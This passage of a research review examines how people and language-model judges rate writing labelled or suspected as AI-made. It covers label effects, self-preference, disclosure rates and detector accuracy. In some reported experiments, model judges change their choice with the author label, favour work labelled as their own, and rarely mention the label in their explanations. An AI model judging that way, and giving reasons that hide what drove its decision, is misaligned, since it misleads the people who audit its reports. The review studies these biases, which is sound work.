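When the models worked from a prompt alone, the experts strongly preferred the human passages, while the lay judges had no clear preference. The lay judges chose the AI passage for quality in 84 of 150 pairs (56%), a margin that could easily arise by chance, so the abstract's claim that they "consistently preferred AI writing" is too strong. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups favoured the AI passages.

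The judges' explanations suggest why the two groups differed. Lay judges often praised writing for flowing well or being easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. The experts wrote more about narrative voice, imagery and what a passage revealed of its characters. They also agreed with each other much more. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the experts scored between 0.41 and 0.67 when judging quality, and the lay judges between 0.07 and 0.22. A lay average near the middle can therefore come from readers with quite different tastes.

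Chakrabarty and Dhillon think fine-tuning won the experts over by removing the clichés, awkward phrasing and over-ornate language they had used to tell AI prose from human prose. A companion study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), supports this. Readers, mainly the MFA-trained ones, were less likely to prefer prompted passages that AI-detection software scored higher. The study also included a much larger group of 516 general readers. For fine-tuned passages, it estimated that an MFA-trained reader would prefer the AI version for quality 58% of the time and a general reader 70% of the time.

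Some of the experts were unsettled to learn who had written the passages they chose. In interviews afterwards, one writer was "pretty horrified", and another admitted to having looked mainly for readability. These reactions came after the judging, so they don't affect the blind result.

Most people who use AI for a letter or a report will not train a model on an author's complete works, so their text will be closer to the prompted passages, which experts disliked and lay judges were divided on. A recruiter who reads application letters all day may share some of the experts' impatience with standard AI phrasing, but these experiments did not include job applications.

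Readers without special training often find AI prose easier to read than human prose. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, people compared unlabelled pairs and found the human text more readable only about 30% of the time. They also tended to assume that a person had written the text they found more readable. Readers who aren't told the author may therefore like an AI text, conclude that a person wrote it, and give it any extra credit they give human work.

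Readers preferred AI work in other blind tests too. Smithsonian magazine describes a poetry experiment in which one group of readers was told nothing about authorship and gave the chatbot's poems higher average ratings than the human ones. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports a similar preference for AI's very short fantasy stories in a poll by the novelist Mark Lawrence. The poll is weak evidence because its 964 voters chose to take part, there were only four stories on each side, and voters knew that AI had written some of the stories, since they had to guess each one's author as well as rate it.

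### Where people and models want different texts

People and models disagree most clearly about product descriptions. Without any label, the human assistants mostly chose descriptions written by people, while the models mostly chose those written by AI, whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written them. An AI-written description would therefore tend to do well with a model that recommends products and badly with a shopper who reads the same page.

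Both people and models tended to prefer GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries to human-written ones. The models' preference was stronger, which would matter if a model had to choose a short list from a large pool, but a person reading the same texts would not generally want to reverse the result.

People and models can share an overall preference and still disagree about individual items. If models choose GPT-4's version of an abstract in 78% of pairs and people choose it in 61% of the same pairs, then in at least 17 pairs out of 100 the models choose an AI abstract that people do not. The equivalent minimum is 12 for films and 53 for products. The true figures may be higher, because the averages don't show whether people and models liked the same AI texts. Even for GPT-3.5's film summaries, which people and models chose at nearly equal rates, the two groups could have usually agreed or liked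 quite different summaries.

For fiction, the evidence covers only human preferences. General readers range from roughly neutral to favourable towards AI text, so a model that also favoured it would not differ much from them. It would differ from the MFA-trained judges on prompted prose, though probably not on fine-tuned prose. This is a prediction, because no model judged the passages in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment. Haverals and Martin did have both people and models judge their style exercises blind, but they used the results mainly as a baseline for measuring the effect of labels.

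The effect of hiding authorship depends on whether people and models disagree about the text itself or only about the label. If they want different texts, as with the product descriptions, they will still disagree when nobody knows who wrote what. If both lean towards the AI version, hiding authorship removes the disclosure penalty, which may be the only thing favouring the person who wrote without AI.

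## What do models do when they are told that AI made the work?

Labeling a cover letter as AI-made could lower its rating from a screening model as well as from a recruiter. Researchers test this by giving models the same work with different statements about who made it. In the most complete of these experiments, by Haverals and Martin, people and models judged the same pairs of style exercises, each with one by Queneau and one by GPT-4.

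### People and models on the same passages

The judges chose the AI version as the better match for the named style at these rates:

| Condition | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The label effect is the reversed-label rate minus the true-label rate, which is 61.5 − 47.8 = 13.7 percentage points for people and 64.1 − 29.8 = 34.3 points for models. Compared with the blind condition, true labels lowered the AI passages' rate by 7.5 points among people and 19.6 among models, while crediting the same passages to Queneau raised it by 6.2 and 14.7 points. The decreases are the relevant figures for an editor who is thinking of requiring disclosure.

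Without labels, the models split almost evenly between Queneau's passage and the AI text, so they did not show the preference for AI text that Laurito and colleagues found with product descriptions. With true labels, they chose Queneau's passage seven times in ten.

All 13 models reacted to the labels more strongly than people did on average. On Cohen's h, a standard measure of the gap between two percentages, the effect was 0.28 for people and ranged from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models. Attention may explain some of this difference. Participants who never look at the label behave as if they were in the blind condition, which pulls the human average towards zero, whereas a model processes every word of its prompt. In the news experiment by Cheong and colleagues, 78.8% of people correctly recalled whether the article had carried an AI disclosure. If the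 same share noticed the labels on the style exercises, the effect among those who noticed would be about 17 points, still only half the models' figure.

The original labels were "AI-generated" and the name of a celebrated author, Queneau, so the comparison involved reputation as well as whether the author was human or AI. Haverals and Martin therefore reran the models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The effect was similar in size with these labels and with an "award-winning AI" label. Removing the randomness from the models' answers made no difference. They ran these checks only on models, so the figure for humans may still include some deference to Queneau.

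GPT-4 might also have been an unrepresentative writer. In a second study, 14 models each rewrote the story in all 30 styles, and the same 14 models judged every version against Queneau's. Over 17,596 judgments, they chose the AI version 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with reversed labels. The label effect, the difference between the last two figures, was 25.8 points. Across the 196 combinations of judge and writer, it ranged from −6.7 points, a slight preference for the AI label, to +70. However, every comparison used one of the same 30 human passages, all by one author in one translation.

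### What the models gave as their reasons

The models in the second study also wrote a short justification for each choice. Haverals and Martin had 5,846 cases in which the same model compared the same two passages twice, once with true labels and once with reversed ones. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of these cases.

Some of those changes could be random, but the other results give a rough estimate of how many. A model that changes its choice when the labels are swapped has followed either the human label both times or the AI label both times. These two shares add up to 32.5%, and the difference between them should be close to the label effect of 25.8 points. So models followed the human label in about 29% of cases and the AI label in about 3%. Random changes would follow each label equally often, so chance can explain only a small part of the 32.5%. In the other two thirds of cases,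 the model chose the same passage regardless of the label.

When models changed their choice, they usually changed their stated standards too. In the Cockney dialect exercise, Barbara Wright's translation uses heavy phonetic spelling, while GPT-4's version mostly adds slang words to ordinary English. In the first study, models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 comparisons with true labels and in 35 of 39 when it was labeled as human work. People's choices on the same exercise shifted by only 11.6 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku praised Wright's "extensive phonetic representation" when the labels were true, while Claude Sonnet 4 called her text "nearly incomprehensible" when they were reversed.

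Taste can't justify preferring GPT-4's lipogram, a text that must avoid the letter "e", because it breaks that rule nine times while Wright's version follows it. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 comparisons with true labels, but in 23 of 36 when told a person had written it. People chose it less often under the false label, in 6 of 33 comparisons, down from 12 of 31. These samples are small, and language models are known to track individual letters poorly, which may have made them rely on the label more than people did.

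The justifications came after the choices, so they don't show how a model decided. They are also a poor guide to whether it used the label at all. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between pairs of answers or stories, each labelled with a sentence stating its supposed source, and then swapped the labels. The models favoured work credited to humans over work credited to a language model, but no model mentioned the source in more than 2% of its explanations. Yet when the labels described the writer of a factual answer as educated or uneducated, one of the models, Qwen3, mentioned the writer's education in 76% of its explanations. An employer who checks a screening model by reading its stated reasons could therefore miss a large penalty for disclosed AI use.

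### Why other experiments find much smaller effects

Cheong and colleagues found a small penalty in models too. The line disclosing AI assistance lowered GPT-4o-mini's ratings of their news article by 0.112 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 0.133, on seven-point scales for qualities such as trustworthiness and writing quality. The drop among the 1,970 people was also statistically significant, and the researchers put the penalty below 0.15 points for both groups. The 2,520 model ratings make the averages precise, but they all come from two small models reading one article.

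The experiment also varied the race and gender of the supposed author. Without a disclosure, GPT-4o-mini rated the article 0.137 points higher when the author was Black than when the author was Asian, and Qwen rated it 0.133 points higher when the author was a woman than when the author was a man. These advantages largely disappeared with a disclosure of AI assistance, so disclosure lowered ratings most for the authors a model had favoured. The penalty human raters gave did not differ significantly by the author's race or gender.

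The penalty may look smaller than in the style exercises partly because Cheong and colleagues asked for ratings rather than forced choices, which can magnify a slight preference. The style exercises also showed the two labels side by side, which prompts a comparison between human and machine that a single article does not. Neither Haverals and Martin nor Cheong and colleagues used both formats, so it is unknown how much of the gap between their results comes from the format.

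Models also seem to rely more on the author's identity when there is no fact to check. Marioriyad and colleagues tested factual answers and stories in the same format. With factual answers, swapping the human and AI labels shifted the choices of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3 and Llama 3 by 6 or 7 percentage points. With stories, the swap shifted those four models' choices by 7 to 25 points, and those of a fifth model, Gemma 3, by 45.

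In one experiment on reasoning, labels strongly affected people's ratings but hardly affected models' ratings. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate how logical online comments were. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalisation. Each person saw one of five labels: human, AI, human with AI assistance, AI with human assistance, or none. On a five-point scale, people rated fallacious comments 3.35 when they were labelled human, 2.53 when labelled AI and 2.40 when unlabelled. Because the AI and unlabelled scores were close, the label effect in this case was almost entirely a bonus for humans. Labels did not have this effect on ratings of sound comments.

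GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels. The labels had a small overall effect on their ratings, but the ratings didn't differ significantly between any two labels after Nahar and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The prompt told the models about the labels, as the instructions had told the people, so missing the labels doesn't explain why the models' ratings were stable. These models may have behaved differently from those in the style exercises because a logical fallacy gives a judge something definite to look for, or because each model saw one comment at a time.

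Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that attributing a statement to an LLM slightly lowered some models' agreement with it and slightly raised another's. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on subjects such as healthcare and the war in Ukraine, then rated their agreement with each one under ten descriptions of its source, giving 192,000 ratings. Compared with no label, naming "an LLM" as the source lowered agreement by 0.85% for Mistral, 0.53% for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34% for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

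The label "a person" moved each model in the same direction as "an LLM" did. Without a label, three of the models agreed with the statements more than they did with either label, and o3-mini agreed less. Much of the apparent reaction to AI may therefore be a reaction to any statement of authorship. Agreement without labels was mostly around 95%, so a label had little room to raise it. Nationality had a far larger effect. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" cut DeepSeek's agreement by 6.18% overall and by 24.43% on international politics.

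### The newest models and a change of filename

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, used a less conspicuous label, the filename. In October 2026 he asked three current models to rate the writing quality of a document from 0 to 10 and changed only its filename, which could end in "from_ChatGPT", "from_Claude" or "from_Sergey", or give no source. He began with four texts of his own, including an exam answer and part of a popular book, and collected 152 ratings for each combination of text, filename and model. He then repeated the test on 90 texts written by AI models, with 12 ratings for each combination.

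| Judge | AI filename, human-written texts | AI filename, AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 | −0.13 |

The middle column compares AI filenames with the average of Sergey's name and no name, and the right-hand column compares them with three human names. All three models gave the AI-written texts lower scores under AI filenames, by almost the same amount. Claude gave Popov's own texts higher scores under AI filenames. Four texts are too few to show which result is typical of human writing.

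Labels also changed the scores of some documents by more than the averages. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude than when it credited a rival model, but scored the book extract 0.56 points lower. For the AI-written texts, Popov estimated that a steady preference for some labels over others accounted for only about 18% of the label-related variation in Claude's scores, and the rest depended on the document. For the other two models, the steady share was about 63%. A writer can't use an average of −0.12 to predict how a label will change the score of a particular letter.

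The way the file reaches the model can reverse the result. In a small check with the exam answer, a filename crediting Claude raised Claude's mark from 3.56 to 4.25 when the name was part of the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when Popov's setup uploaded the file. The wording may matter too, because "from ChatGPT" could mean that ChatGPT sent the document or that it wrote it.

### A preference for AI text under a penalty for AI labels

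A model can rate work lower when it is labeled as AI-made and still prefer AI work to human work. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 150 health questions that human professionals had answered, had GPT-4o answer them too, and showed both sets of answers under true and false labels. Forty people without medical training and eight models rated how much they trusted the answers. All eight models gave higher ratings to answers labeled as human, but they rated GPT-4o's answers above the professionals' whatever the label.

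People also favored both human labels and GPT-4o's answers, but the second preference was stronger. On a five-point scale, a human label raised ratings by 0.13 points and GPT-4o's authorship raised them by 0.23. When every answer was correctly labelled, GPT-4o's averaged 3.78 and the professionals' averaged 3.67, so the AI label reduced GPT-4o's lead without reversing it. For models, which preference was stronger could vary with the kind of work. In the style exercises, models hardly preferred the AI passages when they judged blind, so those passages fell far behind once they were correctly labelled.

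### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

Most of these labels contrast a person with an AI. A model judge is an AI, so it might also react to whether a piece of work is its own. Self-preference is hard to measure in ordinary text because a model that prefers its own essay may have written the best one or may favor a familiar style.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided differences in writing style by having models select story elements instead of writing. They gave ten recent models a list of 200 one-sentence elements, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it found most useful for a story, and did this 30 times. The ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how far the elements depended on one another, and whether the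 story would be worth telling. Although every model chose from the same sentences, a simple classifier could identify which model made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

In the blind ratings, seven of the ten models scored their own selections higher than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues estimated how much higher judges scored their own work after adjusting for each judge's harshness and how well each model's selections scored overall. The average advantage across all ten judges was 0.18 points, but it fell to 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given most selections one of the same two scores. The researchers also found no significant self-preference when they kept all ten judges but let the advantage vary between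 them. It varied widely, so individual models may still favour or disfavour their own work.

The researchers then added labels. For each judge, they matched 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had rated almost equally when blind. The judge rated every selection three times when it was labeled "your own selection" and three times when it was labeled as the work of "another language model". The researchers named no companies because an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues had found that the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, which could reflect the models' reputations.

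The models scored selections labeled "your own selection" 0.43 points higher on average than those labeled "another language model". The actual source of the selection made no significant difference. Compared with their blind ratings, eight of the ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label, and eight gave lower scores under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

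The same contrast also affected ratings of research proposals. On ten-point scales, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

Both labels attributed the selection to a language model, but one raised the judge's scores and the other lowered them. Any claim that models penalise work because AI made it therefore needs to specify which AI. The experiment had no human label, so the lower scores for "another language model" could be a reaction to AI or to anyone other than the judge. If the judge penalises AI work, it should score "a person" above "another language model", whereas if it favours only its own work, it should give both similarly low scores.

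Models do not always favor work that carries their own name. Three of the four models that Germani and Spitale tested agreed less with statements attributed to them. In Popov's experiment, Gemini scored AI-written texts 0.16 points higher when they carried its own family's name than when they carried a rival's. The difference was 0.02 points for GPT, and there was no clear difference for Claude. These results make it hard to predict how a GPT-based screening tool would respond to an applicant's statement that ChatGPT helped with the letter. The tool might treat the letter as its own work, another model's, or a person's.

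### Did models learn the penalty from people?

Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned the human penalty in two stages of training. The label "AI-generated" may often appear with criticism in the text that models first learn from, so it prompts more criticism. Developers then train models to give answers that people prefer, which could teach a model to defer to people and repeat the attitudes it predicts its users hold. Sun and colleagues cautiously suggest that training models to match human preferences may also pass on human shortcuts, such as relying on source labels.

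The idea fits the direction of the label effect in most of these experiments, but there is little evidence for either stage. In preference training, people commonly compare two model-written answers without being told who wrote them, so a penalty for AI labels would have to arise indirectly, for example through a general habit of agreeing with users. The text explanation does not easily account for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which showed the largest label effect of the 13 models, because most of its training text predates ChatGPT and the public complaints about ChatGPT's prose. However, people had written dismissively about computer-made art and poetry long before then.

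In the style exercises, models and people reacted most to the labels on different exercises. Models reacted most on the Cockney, abusive and rhyming-slang exercises, while people reacted most on those built around touch, colours and West Indian speech. On the lipogram, the labels shifted their judgments in opposite directions. If models had simply copied the human penalty, they should apply it in the same places, so these results give little support to that explanation. The comparison is noisy, though, because only about 30 people judged each exercise in each condition.

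Germani and Spitale instead suggest that a model judges whether a text fits its supposed author. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty 85% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese author would be expected to hold the official view. A model judging this way might find dialect convincing from a human but forced from a machine. It would have less reason to treat a false dilemma differently depending on the author, which is consistent with what Nahar and colleagues found.

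Measurements inside open models show that the label's meaning has some effect. Sun and colleagues found that models' ratings were less certain under an AI label than under a human one. Ratings were about as certain with a meaningless placeholder in the same position as with the human label, so the mention of AI caused the drop. Attention, which is how heavily a model weights each part of the prompt, was higher for the label than for the answer, and higher for a human label than for an AI one. But the placeholder received the most attention, so heavy attention to a label does not mean that the model trusts it.

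Researchers could separate the effects of the two training stages by running the blind, true and reversed conditions on one model before and after preference training. Some developers of open models release both versions. A label effect already present in the earlier version would point to the training text, and one that appeared only in the later version would point to preference training. The earlier version may follow instructions badly, so the test would need to compare the probabilities it assigns to the two passages rather than its written answers.

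A more direct but more expensive test would train several small models from scratch on the same text, but remove negative remarks about AI writing for some and add favourable ones for others. If the text explanation is right, the label effect should shrink in the first group and might reverse in the second. If all the models still preferred the human label, something else would have to be the cause, perhaps a broader association between named human authors and good writing.

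## How often do judges learn that AI was used?

The recruiter in the opening case marked the letter down because the applicant had ticked a box disclosing AI use. If the applicant had left it blank, the recruiter would have needed another reason to suspect AI, such as the letter's style, a result from detection software, or a rule that made applicants disclose. Researchers supply the label in experiments, but in ordinary life it usually has to come from the writer, who risks being penalized for it.

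### The incentive to say nothing

Disclosing AI use can hurt even a famous artist's reputation. *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) describes an experiment that Carnevale ran with Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent. All participants heard the same short piece of video game music. Some believed that the Academy Award-winning film composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others that a first-year music student had. Some also read that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology", which damaged both Zimmer's reputation and the student's. The only benefit of Zimmer's fame was that participants assumed he had relied on AI less.

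A second experiment concerned an advertising employee known for creativity. Admitting to using AI for creative work hurt the employee's reputation. Admitting to using it only for administrative tasks, such as scheduling meetings, did slightly less damage, according to FIU News' *AI may boost productivity — but it can hurt a creator’s reputation* (2026). Employees who said they avoided AI because creativity should come from one's own thoughts and experiences had no better reputation than those who said nothing.

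People who avoid AI gain nothing by saying so, so they have little reason to speak up, and AI users who stay quiet blend in with them. If denial did help, most non-users would speak up, and judges could begin to treat silence as an admission. As things stand, AI users are better off disclosing only when they are likely to be caught. If the penalty for getting caught is twice the penalty for disclosing, for example, silence is the better choice until the chance of getting caught passes one half. Carnevale's account gives no figure for the penalty for getting caught.

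People describe similar decisions about disclosing their own AI use. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) was careful about disclosing and explained, "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma." Other respondents would tell colleagues but not clients. Based on interviews with freelancers, *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) defines a category of "passive disclosure", which includes telling clients about AI only when they ask.

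### How many people disclose

The best counts of AI disclosures come from academic publishing, where many journals and conferences ask authors for them. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) searched the methods and acknowledgements of 75,172 papers published since 2023. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) looked for explicit statements that authors had used AI on an article's text. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) counted answers to a question that the JAMA Network's medical journals asked every author. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined two computer science conferences, EMNLP and ICLR.

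| Papers | Where the disclosure appeared | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Leading journals in many fields, since 2023 (He and Bu) | Methods or acknowledgements | 0.1% overall, 0.43% in early 2025 |
| Engineering articles (*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*) | Anywhere outside the reference list | 1.1% in 2024, 3.7% in 2025 |
| JAMA Network submissions, 2023–2025 (Perlis and colleagues) | Answer to a required question | 2.7% overall, 4.2% in May 2025 |
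| EMNLP 2025, accepted papers (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Paper or submission checklist | 40% |
| ICLR 2026, submissions (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Usually a separate section of the paper | 64% |

Much of the variation in disclosure rates comes from differences in field, date and how the venue asks about AI use. In engineering, most disclosures came from Elsevier journals, which ask for a separate declaration. He and Bu's search of methods and acknowledgements would probably miss such declarations, so their 0.1% figure is likely too low. Computer scientists may also feel freer than doctors to admit using AI.

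Judges may learn little from disclosures even when the rate is high. Of the ICLR disclosures, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, a use that surveyed researchers thought rarely needed disclosing. Mohapatra and Pruthi also found the same statement, word for word, in 95 unrelated submissions, and a detector classified it as AI-generated.

These percentages cover all papers, including those whose authors did not use AI. Estimating how many AI users disclose is harder. He and Bu divided the estimated proportion of AI content by the disclosure rate and got about 40 to 1 for early 2025. They describe this as one disclosure for every 40 papers with signs of AI, but they estimated the AI proportion statistically for the papers as a group rather than counting such papers individually. At the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which requires disclosure, fewer than 25% of authors disclosed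 their use of AI, according to a Nature report quoted by Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

Surveys give higher rates of openness. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites a Springer Nature survey in which researchers left around half of their AI use undisclosed. Among PhD students and early-career researchers, the share was more than three quarters. Outside academia, 57% of workers were not open about using AI, according to HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work*. That figure comes from a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted with KPMG and described in the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. People who hide AI use from colleagues may also hide it from researchers. *If You're Very Clever, No One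 Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites evidence that people's reports of their own use are up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's.

He and Bu suggest that authors don't disclose AI use partly because they worry about reviewers' reactions, but also because many don't know the policies or can't tell how much use requires a statement. Times Higher Education mentions only the fear in its headline, *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI*. People who mix their own drafting with a chatbot's may also forget which parts came from where.

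If a quarter of AI users disclose their use and receive the 6.2% penalty found for creative writing, the average penalty across all AI users is about 1.6%, though only those who disclose are penalized.

### What readers assume when nobody tells them

Two experiments at the University of Michigan, with just over 1,300 American participants in total, suggest that readers seldom guess that AI was involved when they aren't told. If they guessed more often, leaving AI use undisclosed, as most people do, would bring less benefit.

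In the first study, Zhu and Molnar (2025, *Blissful (A)Ignorance*) asked 647 people to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a close friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter for a data analyst job, or feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, and the researchers lightly edited them. One group was told nothing about the email's origin. The other three groups read a short description of AI chatbots and were then told, respectively, that Alex had written every word, that a chatbot had written the whole message, or that it could be either. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence, and the researchers combined the ratings into a standardised score.

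| What readers knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

Readers who were told nothing about who wrote the message judged Alex as favourably as those told that Alex had written it, which matches the result of the advertising experiment. The penalty for stated AI authorship was 1.69 standard deviations, about seven times the average for creative writing. However, participants were rating the sender, and had learned that Alex used the chatbot's text unchanged.

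The group that knew it could be either gives a way to estimate suspicion. Zhu and Molnar assumed that an uncertain reader averages the two known cases, weighting each by how likely it seems:

impression when uncertain = (1 − *p*) × impression if human + *p* × impression if AI

Here *p* is the probability the reader assigns to AI. The fall from 0.39 to 0.13 is about a fifth of the fall from 0.39 to −0.94, so *p* is 19.4%. For the cover letter, *p* was only 14.3%. Yet 45.7% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

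The second experiment, seven months later, replaced the emails with a social media post, text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, and a dating profile. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that the 654 new participants were just as unsuspecting. Molnar writes in The Conversation that heavy AI users assumed human authorship as readily as others did when nobody mentioned AI, though he had expected them to be warier. He adds that they punished disclosed AI use slightly less.

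These readers had nothing at stake and saw only one sender. A recruiter comparing fifty letters with the same opening paragraph has more reason to suspect AI. The first experiment took place in November 2024, and readers may have grown more suspicious since.

### Readers who do suspect AI

Molnar told Dolan that his own profession behaves differently. Teachers now look for AI as part of the job, and some see it in writing that may be entirely human. Some students have sued after colleges failed or expelled them on such suspicions, though the lawsuits don't show how common false accusations are.

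Mohapatra and Pruthi describe a 2026 experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which researchers read abstracts. Those who saw no disclosure speculated about who had written the text instead of judging its quality. Disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust. Human abstracts edited by AI scored highest for clarity, while those written entirely by AI scored lowest for quality and trust. If readers already suspect AI, an author who used it only for editing may therefore do better to say so than to let readers assume it did more. Silence would then be a worse choice for that author than the advertising experiment implies.

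Style can count against a writer even when readers never say they suspect AI. The MFA-trained judges of literary imitations tended to reject prompted passages that detection software scored as more AI-like. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale found that editors at AACR journals were substantially more likely to reject manuscripts before peer review if they contained AI-generated text. Editors may have disliked the style, but weaker manuscripts may also be more likely to contain AI text.

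Readers are bad at guessing whether AI was used, as Sears and Weisberg found with short stories, so a penalty for seeming to use AI also falls on people who don't use it. In the Michigan study, just raising the possibility of AI lowered the impression of Alex by 0.30 points, and a person who had written the same email unaided could not have avoided that loss.

### How reliable are detectors?

Detection software can label work when the writer doesn't. It can mistakenly flag human work or miss AI work, and recent studies measure the first error far better than the second.

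Almost all text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was written by people, so it is a good test of how often detectors raise false alarms. Evanko and Di Natale ran a Pangram Labs detector on AACR submissions from 2021 to the third quarter of 2022. It wrongly flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22%), along with 0.07% of methods sections and 0.03% of reviewers' comments. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a study of *JAMA Network Open*, the monthly share of early articles flagged ranged from 0 to 2.2%.

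The difference between a false-alarm rate of 0.22% and one of 2.2% matters when a journal screens thousands of papers. Evanko and Di Natale's detector flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts submitted in 2024. At most about 26 of those flags (1%) would be wrong at the lower rate, and as many as 263 (nearly 10%) at the higher one. Both calculations assume that the detector flags human writing from 2024 no more often than older human writing, but people who read a lot of AI prose may have started to write like it.

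Missed AI use is harder to measure because researchers rarely know which papers contain it. In *JAMA Network Open*, the detector flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors acknowledged using a language model. Some of the rest may have contained too little AI text to reach the detector's 10% threshold. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) found less overlap in economics. The detector flagged about one in seven papers that disclosed AI use, and about one in eight flagged papers disclosed it. Much of this mismatch has an innocent explanation, since most of the economists who disclosed AI use had used it on data or code, which leaves no trace in the prose.

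A judge also learns less from a detector's flag than from a good disclosure. Evanko and Di Natale's software couldn't distinguish text that AI had written from text it had translated or edited, and readers penalise those uses differently. Authors at institutions outside English-speaking countries were more than twice as likely to have AI text detected in their work, so an editor who penalises every flagged paper will mostly penalise people writing in a second language. *Disclosure is not documentation* cites work for the view that detectors are too inaccurate and potentially biased to be the sole basis for an editorial or misconduct decision. None of these error rates come from cover letters, which are shorter and more formulaic than papers.

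### Who has to disclose?

Journals and conferences impose most of the disclosure duties that apply to academic writing. He and Bu found disclosure requirements at 3,556 of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025, and at nearly 800 more by that October. AI content grew at about the same rate in journals with and without policies. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences. The four large societies behind many of these conferences also have policies, but none tells authors exactly which details to disclose.

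The broadest legal duty is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) notes that a later amendment to the Act postponed only certain parts of it. Two of Article 50's duties could put a label on text.

The first is a visible label, and it covers little of the work that employers and journals judge. An organisation or professional who uses AI to produce text must label it only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude private correspondence, fantasy novels, and product descriptions that make no claims about matters such as health or safety. An application letter would almost certainly count as private correspondence. Published text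 is also exempt if a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Academic peer review counts as such a review, but a check by another AI system does not.

The second duty requires companies that provide AI systems to put a machine-readable mark in the text their systems generate and to offer a way to detect it, with an exception for standard editing. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives systems on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to comply, so this duty has only just taken full effect. A cover letter that needs no visible label could still carry a hidden mark. Article 50 doesn't require the employer to look for it, and it is too early to know how well such marks survive editing.

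### What reaches a model judge

Earlier experiments showed that model judges can react to a disclosure, but they can do so only if it is in the material they receive. ICLR encouraged authors to put the disclosure in the paper, so a model reading full submissions would see one in about two-thirds of them. EMNLP also allowed authors to disclose in a checklist, which a model given only the paper would not see. JAMA Network authors disclose by answering a question when they submit, so a model would need that answer as well as the manuscript. In most journals, only a few per cent of papers disclose anything, so a model typically gets the text without a disclosure.

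Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend adding a separate checklist field for the more serious uses of AI, to help reviewers and the people who oversee them. They also suggest hiding disclosures of language help during review, because these can reveal that an author isn't a native speaker. A separate field allows both, since the organisers can decide which judges see it.

The tick box on a job application form works the same way. An employer could also run an AI detector and add its result to the prompt, which would give the model a label that the applicant didn't supply and may not know about.

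## What happens in peer review, where people and models score the same papers?

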